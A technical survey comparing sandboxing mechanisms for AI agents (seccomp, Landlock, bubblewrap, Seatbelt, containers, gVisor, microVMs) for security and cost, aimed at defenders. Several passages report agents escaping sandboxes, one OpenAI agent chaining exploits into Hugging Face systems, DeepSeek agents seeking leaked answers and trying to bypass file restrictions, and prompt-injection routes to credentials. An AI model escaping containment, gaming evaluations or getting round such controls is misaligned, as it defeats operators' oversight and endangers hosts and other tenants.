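# Isolation boundaries for AI agents: processes, containers, V8 isolates and virtual machines compared for security and cost

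## What an isolation boundary does for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. Very often the action is running code, such as a shell command, a script the model has just written, or a package from a public registry. Usually no human has read that code first. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or reach, and an isolation boundary is the mechanism that enforces those limits. Operators of agents mostly choose among four mechanisms. They can restrict an ordinary program with operating-system rules, or use a container, which gives a group of programs its own view of files and network. They can also use a V8 isolate, which is a compartment inside Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, or a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer and runs its own operating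 system.

An isolation boundary works regardless of what the model writes. For example, code inside a sandbox cannot leak a password that never enters the sandbox. A developer could instead have the agent ask a person before each risky action, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of such requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up. Training a model to avoid harmful actions makes them less likely but leaves some chance of one at every step.

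### One step of an agent

A model takes in text and produces text, usually on a provider's servers, and a second program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that works on the developer's machine. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as one to use the "shell" tool to run `cat README.md` in a given directory. The harness runs the command, adds the tool call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

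A destructive tool call is only text until the harness runs it. The resulting program has whatever permissions the harness passes on. On a laptop with no sandbox, it can open everything the developer can, including source code and the keys used to log in to other machines.

### Around the agent, or only around its code

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes two places to put the boundary. In the first pattern, the harness and the code it runs are both inside the sandbox, and the user talks to the agent over a network. In the second, the harness stays outside on a trusted machine and sends each piece of code to a sandbox, which it calls like any other tool.

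Putting everything inside the boundary is easier to build, since the agent runs just as it would on a laptop. But the harness needs a key to call the model, and any code the model writes can then reach that key. Chase also relays an objection from Nuno Campos of Witan Labs that no part of the agent can then have more privileges than its shell. For example, if the agent is allowed to fetch web pages, so is every script it generates.

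*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers first built a hosted agent service with the harness, the session log and the generated code in a single container. A prompt injection (text planted in something the agent reads, so that it follows a stranger's instructions) "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to find the credentials there. If the container crashed, the session was also lost. The engineers then moved the harness out of the container. The harness calls the container with a name and an input, and gets a string back. If a container dies, the tool call fails and the harness can start another container.

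The narrower boundary covers only what passes through it. The sandbox in Codex CLI applies to the built-in shell tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside services into agents, run outside the sandbox and need their own protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns more generally that a single unsandboxed helper tool or unfiltered channel makes the protection incomplete, and that launching the whole agent in a sandbox removes most of this concern.

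The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, with no outside process that could grant an exception. Claude Code, its coding agent, does have such a process, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get it to run a command unsandboxed. But any failure while Cowork's virtual machine started left the user with an unresponsive application, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Anthropic judges the loss of security minimal. That seems right for the generated code, since the virtual machine still controls its access to files and the network. It is less obvious for the local MCP tools, which also moved out and which Anthropic now treats like any other software a user chooses to install.

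Practice remains divided on whether to run the harness inside the sandbox with the tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping it outside and describes the combined arrangement as convenient for prototypes. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes cloud platforms that put both in one microVM, a virtual machine with very few emulated devices.

### Processes, kernels and hypervisors

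All four mechanisms build on, or work around, the division between processes and the kernel that every modern operating system makes. A process is a running program. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, and it controls memory, files, devices and the processes themselves. *Kernel*, a set of Harvard CS 61 course notes, explains that the processor helps enforce this division by keeping the current privilege level in a register and allowing certain instructions only at the kernel's level. If an ordinary process tries one, the processor stops it and switches to the kernel, which generally kills the process. A hardware timer also interrupts running processes at intervals, so an endless loop cannot hold the processor forever.

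Virtual memory keeps processes out of each other's data. Every address a program uses is virtual, and the processor translates it using a table that the kernel has prepared. Harvard CS 61 models this table as a function that maps a virtual address to either a physical location in memory or a fault. The kernel can give each process a different table, so that the same virtual address leads to different physical locations in two processes, and a process has no address for memory that its table leaves out.

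A process that wants to open a file or send data over a network has to ask the kernel, using a request called a system call. The process puts its arguments in registers and executes a special instruction. The processor then jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel, and the process cannot choose a different one. The kernel handles the request and later lets the process resume. Most operating systems offer a few hundred system calls, according to Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook chapter *Mechanism*.

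A hypervisor adds a layer beneath the kernel that uses processor support to run several operating systems on one machine and keep them apart. Each of these operating systems, called a guest, has its own kernel and what looks like its own hardware. Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the real processor, which is far faster than imitating a computer in software. When a program in a virtual machine makes a system call, the guest's kernel handles it, and the call does not reach the kernel of the host (the physical machine and its operating system).

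### Mistakes, misleading text and hostile tenants

The simplest threat is an agent that makes a mistake. In September 2026 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's account of Claude Code deleting 48,218 files from a live project. The agent had been rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent mistook the junctions for real folders and followed them into the working files. The account comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. A sandbox without write access to the live project would have prevented the deletions.

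An agent can also do harm because of something it has read. Web pages, documents and tool output all enter the same prompt as the user's instructions. Anthropic describes a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a README file containing malicious instructions into the model's context. The agent may make no mistakes in the commands it then writes, but they run with the user's permissions and can send private data to a stranger.

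A tenant is a customer or user whose code shares a machine with other people's code. A hostile tenant writes the attack himself, so he doesn't need to persuade a model of anything. He can take his time preparing it, rent a sandbox, and try again when it fails. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a container-isolation product, lists web hosts and other services that let users upload and run code as among the more exposed.

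Researchers disagree about how much these differences should matter to a designer. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a process sandbox for developers' machines. They assume that an attacker may influence the code, but they trust the host's kernel and leave kernel bugs out of scope. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Apple computers. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox and considers the reason for its hostility irrelevant.

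Wang and Zheng's assumption holds for a clumsy agent and many misled ones, but not for a tenant who arrives with a working kernel exploit. It may not keep holding for agents, because more capable models get further without an attacker's help. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that found and chained several vulnerabilities, left its sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

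Code that escapes a sandbox can take control of the host machine or its files, and one tenant's code can read or disturb another tenant's data. An escape to the host usually exposes the other tenants too, but a tenant can sometimes reach another without taking over the host, through a flaw in something they share or by timing the hardware they both use. On a laptop with one user, the host is nearly the whole concern. On a service such as claude.ai, which runs code on Anthropic's servers, the company has to protect both its own infrastructure and the tenants from one another. Data leaving through a network connection the sandbox permits is a separate problem, because it doesn't require breaching the boundary.

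### What the two sides still share

The attack surface of a sandbox is all the code that a program inside it can reach and might exploit through a bug. It therefore helps to compare boundaries by the code that the two sides still share.

A restricted process or an ordinary container relies on the host's kernel to enforce its boundary. Rules can forbid many system calls, but the gVisor project, which develops a different kind of container sandbox, points out that the program can still call the same kernel that enforces them. Attackers can exploit Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux bug, through operations that the kernel deliberately offers to programs. gVisor's *Security Model* describes how an attacker opens a particular system file or makes a particular tracing call, then uses several threads to trigger a race condition, a flaw that appears only when operations overlap in a certain order. The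 attacker then gains control of a page of memory that belongs to the system.

Many V8 isolates can run in one process, so their tenants share the JavaScript engine as well as the kernel. Virtual memory alone does not separate the tenants' data in that process, so the engine has to do it.

A virtual machine shares less of the ordinary system-call interface with the host. The code inside makes system calls to its own kernel, and the shared parts are the hypervisor, the software that emulates devices, and the parts of the host's kernel on which those depend. gVisor achieves a similar effect by handling the sandboxed code's system calls in a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and passes none of them straight through to the host. In both designs, a program's attempt to read a file may still lead the host's kernel to perform a read, but the layer in between creates that request, so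 the program cannot choose its exact arguments.

Ranking boundaries by the number of calls they let through is a mistake, because a short list of shared functions offers little protection if one of them is complicated and full of bugs. The gVisor project, which has its own design to defend, notes that device-emulation code in a host's kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, and that virtualization hardware does not make a system safe by itself. Sandboxes on one machine also share its physical hardware, whatever software separates them.

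### What a boundary costs

Cold start is the time from requesting a new sandbox to running the first useful instruction in it, with nothing prepared in advance. Claimed cold-start times depend on the endpoint used, because a virtual machine whose kernel has booted may still have to load Python and fetch a repository before it can do anything for an agent.

Resident memory is the physical memory a sandbox holds at a given moment, excluding memory it has only reserved or might use later. A virtual machine has two such figures, one measured in the guest and one on the host, because the host can keep holding memory that guest programs have already freed. Wu and colleagues describe this as a particular problem for agents, whose memory use jumps when a tool runs and falls when it exits, while the memory held by the host stays near the peak.

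Density is the number of sandboxes that one machine can run without failures or unacceptable slowdown. It depends on resident memory, processor use and how far the operator is willing to overcommit. Overcommitting means allocating more in total than the machine has, because few sandboxes use their full share at once.

Running overhead is the extra time a task takes inside the boundary compared with outside it. It varies with the type of task. A boundary that slows down a program opening thousands of small files may barely slow pure calculation.

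Improving one of these can worsen another. In gVisor's example, a guest operating system keeps its own copy of recently read disk data. This makes later reads faster, but the host may hold the same data, and the duplicate takes up memory that another sandbox could use.

### A snippet and a session

Two kinds of work serve as the yardstick in what follows, and they pull in opposite directions.

The first is a code snippet that runs for milliseconds. The model writes a few lines to add up a column or reshape the reply from a web service, the code returns its answer, and the sandbox is no longer needed. It may need no shell and no installed packages. Wang and Zheng observe that a single task may install a package, run tests, download a file or execute a snippet of generated Python dozens of times a minute. If a snippet needs 50 milliseconds and the sandbox takes another 50 to start, the user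 waits twice as long.

The second is a coding session that needs a full Linux machine for many minutes, sometimes hours. According to OpenAI, this kind of work can involve a directory of files, a shell, installed packages, a port for previewing a running application, and a way to pause for human review and resume in the same workspace. Five seconds of startup adds less than half a percent to a twenty-minute session. Memory use matters more than startup time here, because the sandbox takes up memory on the machine throughout the session, including the long stretches when the harness is only waiting for the model to reply.

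The same agent session can run as one long workload or a series of short snippets, depending on where the operator places the boundary. If the operator keeps one sandbox open for the whole session, it starts only once but uses memory the entire time. If the operator opens a fresh sandbox for every command, each command has to wait for its sandbox to start and needs some way to get back the files that the last one left behind.

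## Restricting an ordinary process with operating-system rules

In the lightest boundary, the harness runs a command as an ordinary process that gives up some of its rights before any generated code runs. This needs no second operating system or separate set of installed files. Linux makes it easy because a program starts another by first copying itself, and the copy then replaces itself with the new program. Between these two steps, a sandboxing tool loads rules into the kernel. The new program and every process it launches run under those rules and cannot remove them.

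### Rules on Linux and on a Mac

On Linux, seccomp filters system calls. A process loads a short program, called a filter, into the kernel, which runs it each time the process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, and can respond by, for example, allowing the call, making it fail with an error, or killing the process. This works well for banning a whole kind of call, but it cannot ban opening one particular file, because the filter receives only the memory address of the file's name and cannot read the name stored there. A process without administrator rights must first set a flag called "no new privileges", so that programs such as `sudo` cannot raise its rights after the filter is loaded.

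Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files. The process lists the kinds of access to control, such as writing or deleting, and allows some of them in particular directories. The kernel refuses them everywhere else. According to the Linux kernel documentation, child processes inherit the policy, and a process can tighten it later but never remove it. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) tested Landlock and seccomp together on web portals that run scientific software. Attempts to get around the file rules with `sudo` all failed. It found the combination suitable for sandboxing an application, as long as something else blocked UDP, a network protocol that Landlock did not cover. The kernel documentation lists UDP rights for version 7.2 but not for 7.1, so a sandbox on an older kernel still has to block UDP another way.

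Bubblewrap is a small launcher that uses namespaces, the kernel feature behind containers, to give a process its own view of the system. It can mount the whole disk as read-only, then the project folder as writable, then the `.git` folder inside the project as read-only again. It can also put the process in a new network namespace, which has no connection to the outside. Creating these views normally requires administrator rights, but bubblewrap avoids this with a user namespace, which gives an ordinary user those rights over the new view only. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts user namespaces by default because they also let ordinary users reach kernel code they otherwise couldn't. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for its Codex coding agent, recommends loading a security profile that exempts bubblewrap from this restriction.

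macOS has a single built-in system called Seatbelt. The harness launches a command through a program named `sandbox-exec` and supplies a profile, a text that lists which operations the kernel should allow. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a post from the company behind the Cursor code editor, notes that Chrome and Apple's own system applications also rely on Seatbelt.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the company's sandboxing tool forbids changes to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks its rules at each write, so the ban also covers a repository that the agent clones during a session. On Linux, the tool builds its list of forbidden paths once, at launch, so the list doesn't include repositories cloned later.

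### One package install, call by call

Suppose a developer on Linux has turned on the sandbox in Claude Code, and the model generates the command `npm install`, which downloads the JavaScript packages a project needs. The harness starts bubblewrap, which builds the restricted view and starts npm inside it.

npm opens `package.json`, the project's list of packages, and the system call enters the kernel. If there is a seccomp filter, it runs first and lets the call pass. The kernel then looks up the path in npm's own view of the disk, checks the ordinary file permissions and any Landlock rules, and returns an open file. Next npm contacts the package registry. Its network namespace has no outside connection, so the request goes through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, and the user normally gets a prompt the first time. npm then writes the packages into a folder inside the project,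 where writing is allowed.

Some packages come with a script that npm can run during installation. Suppose one of these scripts tries to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The script is a descendant of the original command, so it has the same restricted view. `.bashrc` is in a read-only part of that view, so the kernel rejects the write with the error "Read-only file system". The script may ignore the error, or it may quit, in which case npm usually reports a failed install. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a person who approves `npm install` judges only that command, while the sandbox limits the whole chain of processes that follows.

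The harness passes the error back to the model like any other output. A legitimate install can run into the same refusal, since npm keeps a cache in the user's home folder, outside the project. The model might then choose a cache folder inside the project, or the user can grant access to the extra path. The model can also ask to run the command again without the sandbox, which the user usually has to approve. But according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, if the user has already saved a rule that always allows the command, that rule also approves the unsandboxed retry, with no prompt. Users and administrators can disable these retries.

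### Sandlock

*Sandlock*, the process sandbox that Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, tries to do more with the same Linux features. It aims to run without administrator rights, and to start in under 10 milliseconds with almost no slowdown afterwards. It also aims to let the harness change the rules while a command is running, connect several commands that have different rights, and let the user undo changes to files.

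Some limits are known before the command starts, such as which folders it may write to. Sandlock turns these into Landlock rules and seccomp filters, which the kernel enforces on its own. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as whether to allow a connection, which can depend on the address the command supplies. For system calls that need such a decision, Sandlock uses a seccomp feature called user notification, in which the kernel pauses the calling thread and hands the call to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

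Checking a call from outside the process makes a race possible. The supervisor might read an approved address from the command's memory, and another thread might replace it before the kernel reads it again. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself using a duplicate of the command's socket. When the harness needs to inspect the arguments of a program about to start, the supervisor first freezes every process that could change them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.

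A developer can attach a function that watches these events and tightens the rules, for example by cutting off the network once an install has finished and the tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn that recognizing a program by its name is only a signal, because hostile code can rename the program. Sandlock can also send all file writes to a separate layer, which the user inspects and then merges or throws away. This would let them undo a mistaken deletion.

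Connected commands offer some protection against prompt injection. In the paper's example, one command can read a private data file and pass its contents to a second command that has no access to the file's folder. A developer could also give network access only to a stage that never receives untrusted text. The protection depends on dividing the work sensibly, and a hijacked first stage can still send misleading data to the next one.

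Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory. Running `/bin/echo`, a program that only prints its arguments, took about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock accounted for 5. Docker, a widely used container tool, took about 44 times as long. For the 50-millisecond snippet that serves as a yardstick here, Sandlock would add roughly a tenth to the wait, while a new Docker container would make it several times longer. The paper also compares Sandlock with gVisor, with the microVM system Firecracker, and with the launchers firejail and bubblewrap:

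| Mechanism | Approximate startup | Usable without administrator rights | Control of system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Yes | seccomp |
| firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | Yes | seccomp |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | No | Not applicable |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Yes | Second kernel |
| Docker, set up to run without administrator rights | 300 ms | Yes, after some setup | seccomp, default filter |

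The evaluation describes test runs only for Sandlock, Docker and an unconfined process, so the other startup times are best taken as rough guides.

To measure running overhead, Wang and Zheng used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. It handled about 75,200 writes per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its unconfined speed. This test is close to a best case for Sandlock because it used only rules that the kernel enforces by itself, and Redis rarely opens files. A package install may open thousands of files, and if Sandlock is diverting file writes, each call to open a file goes to the supervisor.

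The paper has no timings for an install of this kind, but it reports that passing network messages through the supervisor raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. If the added delay for opening a file were similar, opening 10,000 files would take about a third of a second longer, which is hardly noticeable in a twenty-minute coding session. For many short snippets, Sandlock can load a program once and then make about 1,900 confined copies of it per second.

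Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the rules, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, connecting to an unlisted host and starting too many processes. Sandlock passed all ten. The checks confirm that it applies its rules as written, but none was a serious attempt to break out. Some of its limits are meant for buggy code rather than hostile code. For example, its memory cap counts the memory a program requests through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng recommend the kernel's own resource controls against a program trying to exhaust the machine.

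### The sandboxes built into coding agents

The companies that make coding agents adopted these rules largely to reduce the number of approval prompts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes the same approval fatigue at Cursor that Anthropic found in its own data, and reports that it gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once. After Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%.

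The sandbox in Claude Code uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, and it is off until the user turns it on. Shell commands can then write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they have no direct route to the network. They can still read nearly the whole disk, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user forbids it. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, though a setting prevents it from starting instead. The built-in file tools and local MCP servers run outside this sandbox. Anthropic also publishes the underlying package, sandbox-runtime, which is still a research preview and can put the whole agent inside the same kind of boundary.

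Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. They can write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access, so `npm install` needs the user's approval to reach the registry. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) described a Linux version that used Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the default, and *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Landlock as a fallback for systems where bubblewrap is unavailable. Bubblewrap makes it easier to keep `.git` read-only within a writable project, because a Landlock rule that makes a folder writable covers everything inside it.

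Without that `.git` rule, a sandboxed command could write a script that later runs outside the sandbox. The code editor Zed, which also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, doesn't let the agent even request write access to `.git`, because Git hooks run outside the sandbox.

Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen recounts in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's first prototype tried to block the network by pointing the usual proxy settings at a dead address and putting fake `ssh` programs ahead of the real ones. This stopped ordinary tools, but any program that opened its own connection could still reach the network. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account and uses the firewall to block that account's outgoing traffic. Setting this up requires administrator rights. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows,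 so Windows users have to run it inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a container or a virtual machine.

### The kernel stays within reach

Landlock and namespaces limit which files and connections a process can use, but they do much less to limit which parts of the kernel it can run. A process that is allowed to write to only one folder may therefore still be able to exploit a kernel bug like Dirty Cow.

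Seccomp can stop a process from reaching parts of the kernel's code, but coding agents make little use of it for that purpose. Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. The Codex filter that Vaughan describes targets network calls. Sandlock's filter blocks some calls that Landlock cannot control, sends others to the supervisor, and allows the rest.

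A tighter filter would be hard to write for this kind of work. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, also uses namespaces and seccomp on Linux, but its developers wrote most of the code they are confining and can find out which system calls it needs. Wiesen points out that Codex, by contrast, runs shells, package managers, build tools and any other program the agent chooses. These programs routinely start processes, map memory and open sockets, so a filter that banned such calls would break many builds.

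The software that sets up the rules can also have flaws. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since fixed, that could leave the network open when the user's policy allowed no domains.

### An agent on its owner's laptop

A shared kernel is often an acceptable risk on a developer's own machine, where there are no other tenants to protect. Agent mistakes and most injected instructions do damage through ordinary commands. Once a sandbox blocks those, an attacker has to find something the rules overlook or get the agent to run a working kernel exploit.

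Wiesen's team considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, and recognized that it offered stronger isolation. But Codex needs to work on the user's actual files with their own tools, and Windows Sandbox isn't available on home editions of Windows. Developers who don't install a stronger boundary often have no boundary at all, so a weaker one that they leave switched on will probably prevent more harm.

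The project remains exposed, because the agent must be able to change it. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) compares 14 sandboxes for coding agents and notes that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but "doesn't protect the sandbox from itself". The argument for relying on operating-system rules on a laptop also weakens as models grow more capable, and when nobody is watching the agent. Anthropic advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone for fully unattended runs, and recommends a virtual machine where a security policy requires a separate kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, rather than their own system, for hostile tenants on a shared machine.

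## Containers and gVisor

A restricted process uses the files and tools already on its owner's machine, whereas a container starts from an image, a packaged set of files such as an Ubuntu system with Python installed. Containers suit an operator who has to give thousands of agents a clean machine each, often with different software on each.

### How a container starts

Suppose a harness uses Docker to run `python test.py` in a new container with 4 GB of memory and four processor cores. Docker starts a small program named runc, which has the kernel build the container piece by piece.

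A container gets its files from an image, which is a stack of read-only layers, perhaps with Ubuntu at the bottom, Python above it and the project's code on top. The Linux feature overlayfs merges the layers into one directory tree. If two layers contain the same file, the program gets the version from the higher layer. Each container adds an empty writable layer on top to hold its changes, so many containers can start from one image without altering it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs sandboxes to train and test its agents. The platform keeps the operating system, each task's code and each tool in separate layers, so engineers can upgrade a tool by rebuilding only its layer.

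Layering can make writes slow, because the kernel has to copy a file up from a lower layer before a program can change it. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) measured a median of 1.1 MB per second for writing 256 MB through overlayfs on a cloud server with a fast disk. Writes to a folder mounted directly from the host reached 194 MB per second. On a Mac, the two were about equally fast.

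Next, runc has the kernel create a set of namespaces, each covering one kind of resource. A mount namespace holds the container's own list of file systems. Once runc has made the merged tree the root folder, the program has no path to the rest of the host's disk. In a process namespace, the program can list and signal only the container's processes, which are numbered from 1. A network namespace has its own addresses and ports, which Docker connects to the host through a virtual switch. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* found that this connection added only about 0.04 milliseconds on the same server.

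Namespaces control what a container's processes can see, and control groups limit how much they can use. The kernel puts the processes in a group and tracks their total use. If they use up their share of processor time, they wait. If they reach the memory limit and the kernel cannot free enough, it kills one of them. A limit on the number of processes stops a program that endlessly copies itself. These limits cover only what the kernel counts against the group. When one of DeepSeek's agents ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, the service that recorded its output filled tens of gigabytes of storage.

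The process still runs as root, the administrator account, so runc now removes most of its privileges. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel, and runc drops all but a short list. It usually also loads a seccomp filter and a profile for AppArmor, a Linux system whose rules on files and sockets apply even to root. Finally, runc replaces itself with `python`, and the script begins.

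The script's system calls now go straight to the host's kernel. When `test.py` opens a file, the kernel runs the same code as for any other program on the machine, except that it looks up the path in the container's mount namespace. The script can therefore trigger a bug in that code unless a filter blocks the call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes (a system for running containers on many machines), concludes that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

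### Root, rootless containers and Docker inside Docker

In a standard Docker installation, root inside the container has the same user ID, 0, as root on the host. If an operator mounts the wrong host folder into the container, a program running as root in the container can change the files in that folder as root on the host.

Rootless containers avoid this by running the whole container tool as an ordinary user. The tool first creates a user namespace, which maps user IDs inside the container to user IDs on the host, so user 0 inside might be user 100000 outside. The program can still install packages and change file ownership inside the container, but the kernel uses the outside ID when it checks access to the host's files.

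This protects well against configuration mistakes and against bugs in Docker itself. It does much less against a kernel exploit, because code that controls the kernel can ignore the permission checks. User namespaces can even help such an exploit, which is why Ubuntu restricts them.

Coding agents often need Docker, since a project's tests may start a database in a container. The easiest way to provide it is to mount the host's Docker socket, which programs use to send requests to the Docker service, in the agent's container. That service normally runs as root on the host, so the agent's code can use it to start a new container with the host's entire disk mounted as writable. The agent's container then provides almost no isolation from the host.

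The other common method is to run a second Docker service inside the agent's container. This service has to mount file systems and create namespaces, and the outer container's rules forbid both. Operators usually solve this by starting the outer container with Docker's "privileged" flag, which restores all of root's capabilities, turns off the seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile, and exposes the host's devices. A program with those rights can mount the host's disk. Running the inner Docker service rootless requires fewer rights, but the operator still has to relax some of the outer container's rules.

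DSec runs Docker for such tasks inside a microVM, where the agent has root access only to the guest's kernel. Docker's standard storage driver cannot keep its data on overlayfs, so DSec stores that data on a separate disk with an ordinary file system.

### When an agent crashes the kernel

A kernel shared by many agents can crash, though much of the concern about sharing one is about attackers. One unit of DSec has about 160 machines and starts around 3 million sandboxes a day. Containers are DSec's main choice for software-engineering tasks, and Huang and colleagues report two occasions when an agent in a container crashed the underlying kernel.

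In the first case, an agent ran `grep`, a text search, on every file from the root folder down. The search entered `/proc`, a folder where the kernel generates each file's contents when a program reads it, rather than storing them on disk. One of these files, `/proc/kpagecgroup`, lists the control group responsible for each page of memory, and reading it triggered a kernel bug. In the second case, an agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine as a security exercise, but the attack commands ran in the agent's own container and crashed its kernel.

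Neither agent was trying to damage the platform, and the first did something a hurried programmer might do. But a kernel crash stops every container on that kernel, and DSec has run at least 3,200 containers on a single machine. Half of its containers live longer than 17 minutes, and a few last more than three hours, so a crash can destroy a lot of unfinished work. Huang and colleagues point out that in training, outages can also make agents fail tasks, which corrupts the scores the model learns from.

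A third incident was more deliberate. DeepSeek had restricted which files agents could read because some were looking for leaked answers. One agent tried to get around this with a low-level command that swaps the contents of two files on disk. The attempt corrupted the file system's records, and the file system shut down. DeepSeek uses AppArmor and network rules against such cheating, but Huang and colleagues say these controls are not a general defense against agents that trigger kernel bugs.

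DSec runs its containers inside virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so a kernel crash stops the containers in that virtual machine but leaves the host running. The number of containers lost depends on how large the operator makes each virtual machine. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the virtual machines for containers had 192 processor threads and 512 GB of memory, and one test spread 8,192 containers over ten physical machines. If each physical machine ran one such virtual machine, a single crash would have stopped about 800 containers.

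DSec also limits the damage by separating users, though this means fewer sandboxes fit on each machine. Separating users seems the more important choice where customers don't trust each other. With one virtual machine per customer, a customer's agents can still crash one another, but an attacker who exploits the kernel from a container gets only their own agents' data unless they also break out of the virtual machine.

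Containers that share a kernel can also slow each other down, even when the kernel has no bugs. The kernel protects its internal data with locks, which only one task can hold at a time, and control groups don't divide the waiting time among containers. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory-intensive program and added a competing neighbor every ten minutes, up to seven. The program slowed down under both runc and gVisor, but not in Firecracker microVMs. Once a microVM has received its memory from the host, its own kernel handles further allocations.

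### One file read, from the program to the disk

gVisor comes as a program named runsc that takes the place of runc, so operators can keep their images and most of their Docker or Kubernetes setup. The second kernel that it gives each sandbox is called the Sentry, and it has its own code for system calls, memory management, file systems and networking. A second process, the Gofer, has slightly more privileges and serves files from the host.

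When a Python script in the sandbox opens `/data/sales.csv`, which the operator has mounted from the host, Python executes the usual system call instruction and the processor enters the host's kernel. There a seccomp filter stops the call and has the kernel send the process a signal. A handler that gVisor has installed inside the Python process catches the signal, writes the call's number and arguments into memory shared with the Sentry, and waits for a reply.

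The Sentry looks up the path in its own table of file systems. It can usually handle the request itself if the file is in `/proc` or in a temporary folder held in the sandbox's memory. Since `/data` is on the host, the Sentry in gVisor's original design sends a request to the Gofer, which opens the file and returns a descriptor (a reference to an open file). The Sentry keeps this descriptor and gives Python a number that is valid only inside the sandbox.

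Python then calls `read` with that number, and the handler passes this call on in the same way. The Sentry makes its own read call to the host kernel, using the descriptor from the Gofer, and puts the data in Python's memory.

Sending file requests through the Gofer was slow, so the project added a mode called directfs, in which the Sentry opens host files itself and relies on Linux's file-system isolation to keep it within the permitted folders. gVisor (2023) reported that looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast and that realistic workloads took 12% less time. The project says this doesn't compromise security, but the Sentry's filter has to allow opening files, so an attacker who took over the Sentry could do somewhat more.

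The interception method in this example is Systrap, the current default. According to *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023), Systrap replaced a method based on ptrace, the Linux feature that debuggers use, which was much slower because it handed control to the Sentry through the kernel at every call. Systrap also has a shortcut on x86 processors. Programs commonly make a system call with a five-byte instruction that loads the call's number, followed by a two-byte instruction that enters the kernel. When Systrap detects this pattern, it can replace the seven bytes with a jump to gVisor's handler, which just fits in that space. Later calls from that spot then avoid both the filter and the signal. A hostile program can avoid the pattern, but the filter then catches its calls as before.

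gVisor can also intercept calls with KVM, the part of Linux that uses the processor's support for virtual machines. This works well on a physical machine but is generally slower than Systrap inside a virtual machine, where most cloud customers run their software.

### The host calls that remain

The Sentry handles some system calls without using the host. If a program requests its process ID, the Sentry reads it from its own table of the sandbox's processes. Other calls use the host indirectly. For example, when one program in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may make a system call to the host's kernel to put a thread to sleep until the data arrives.

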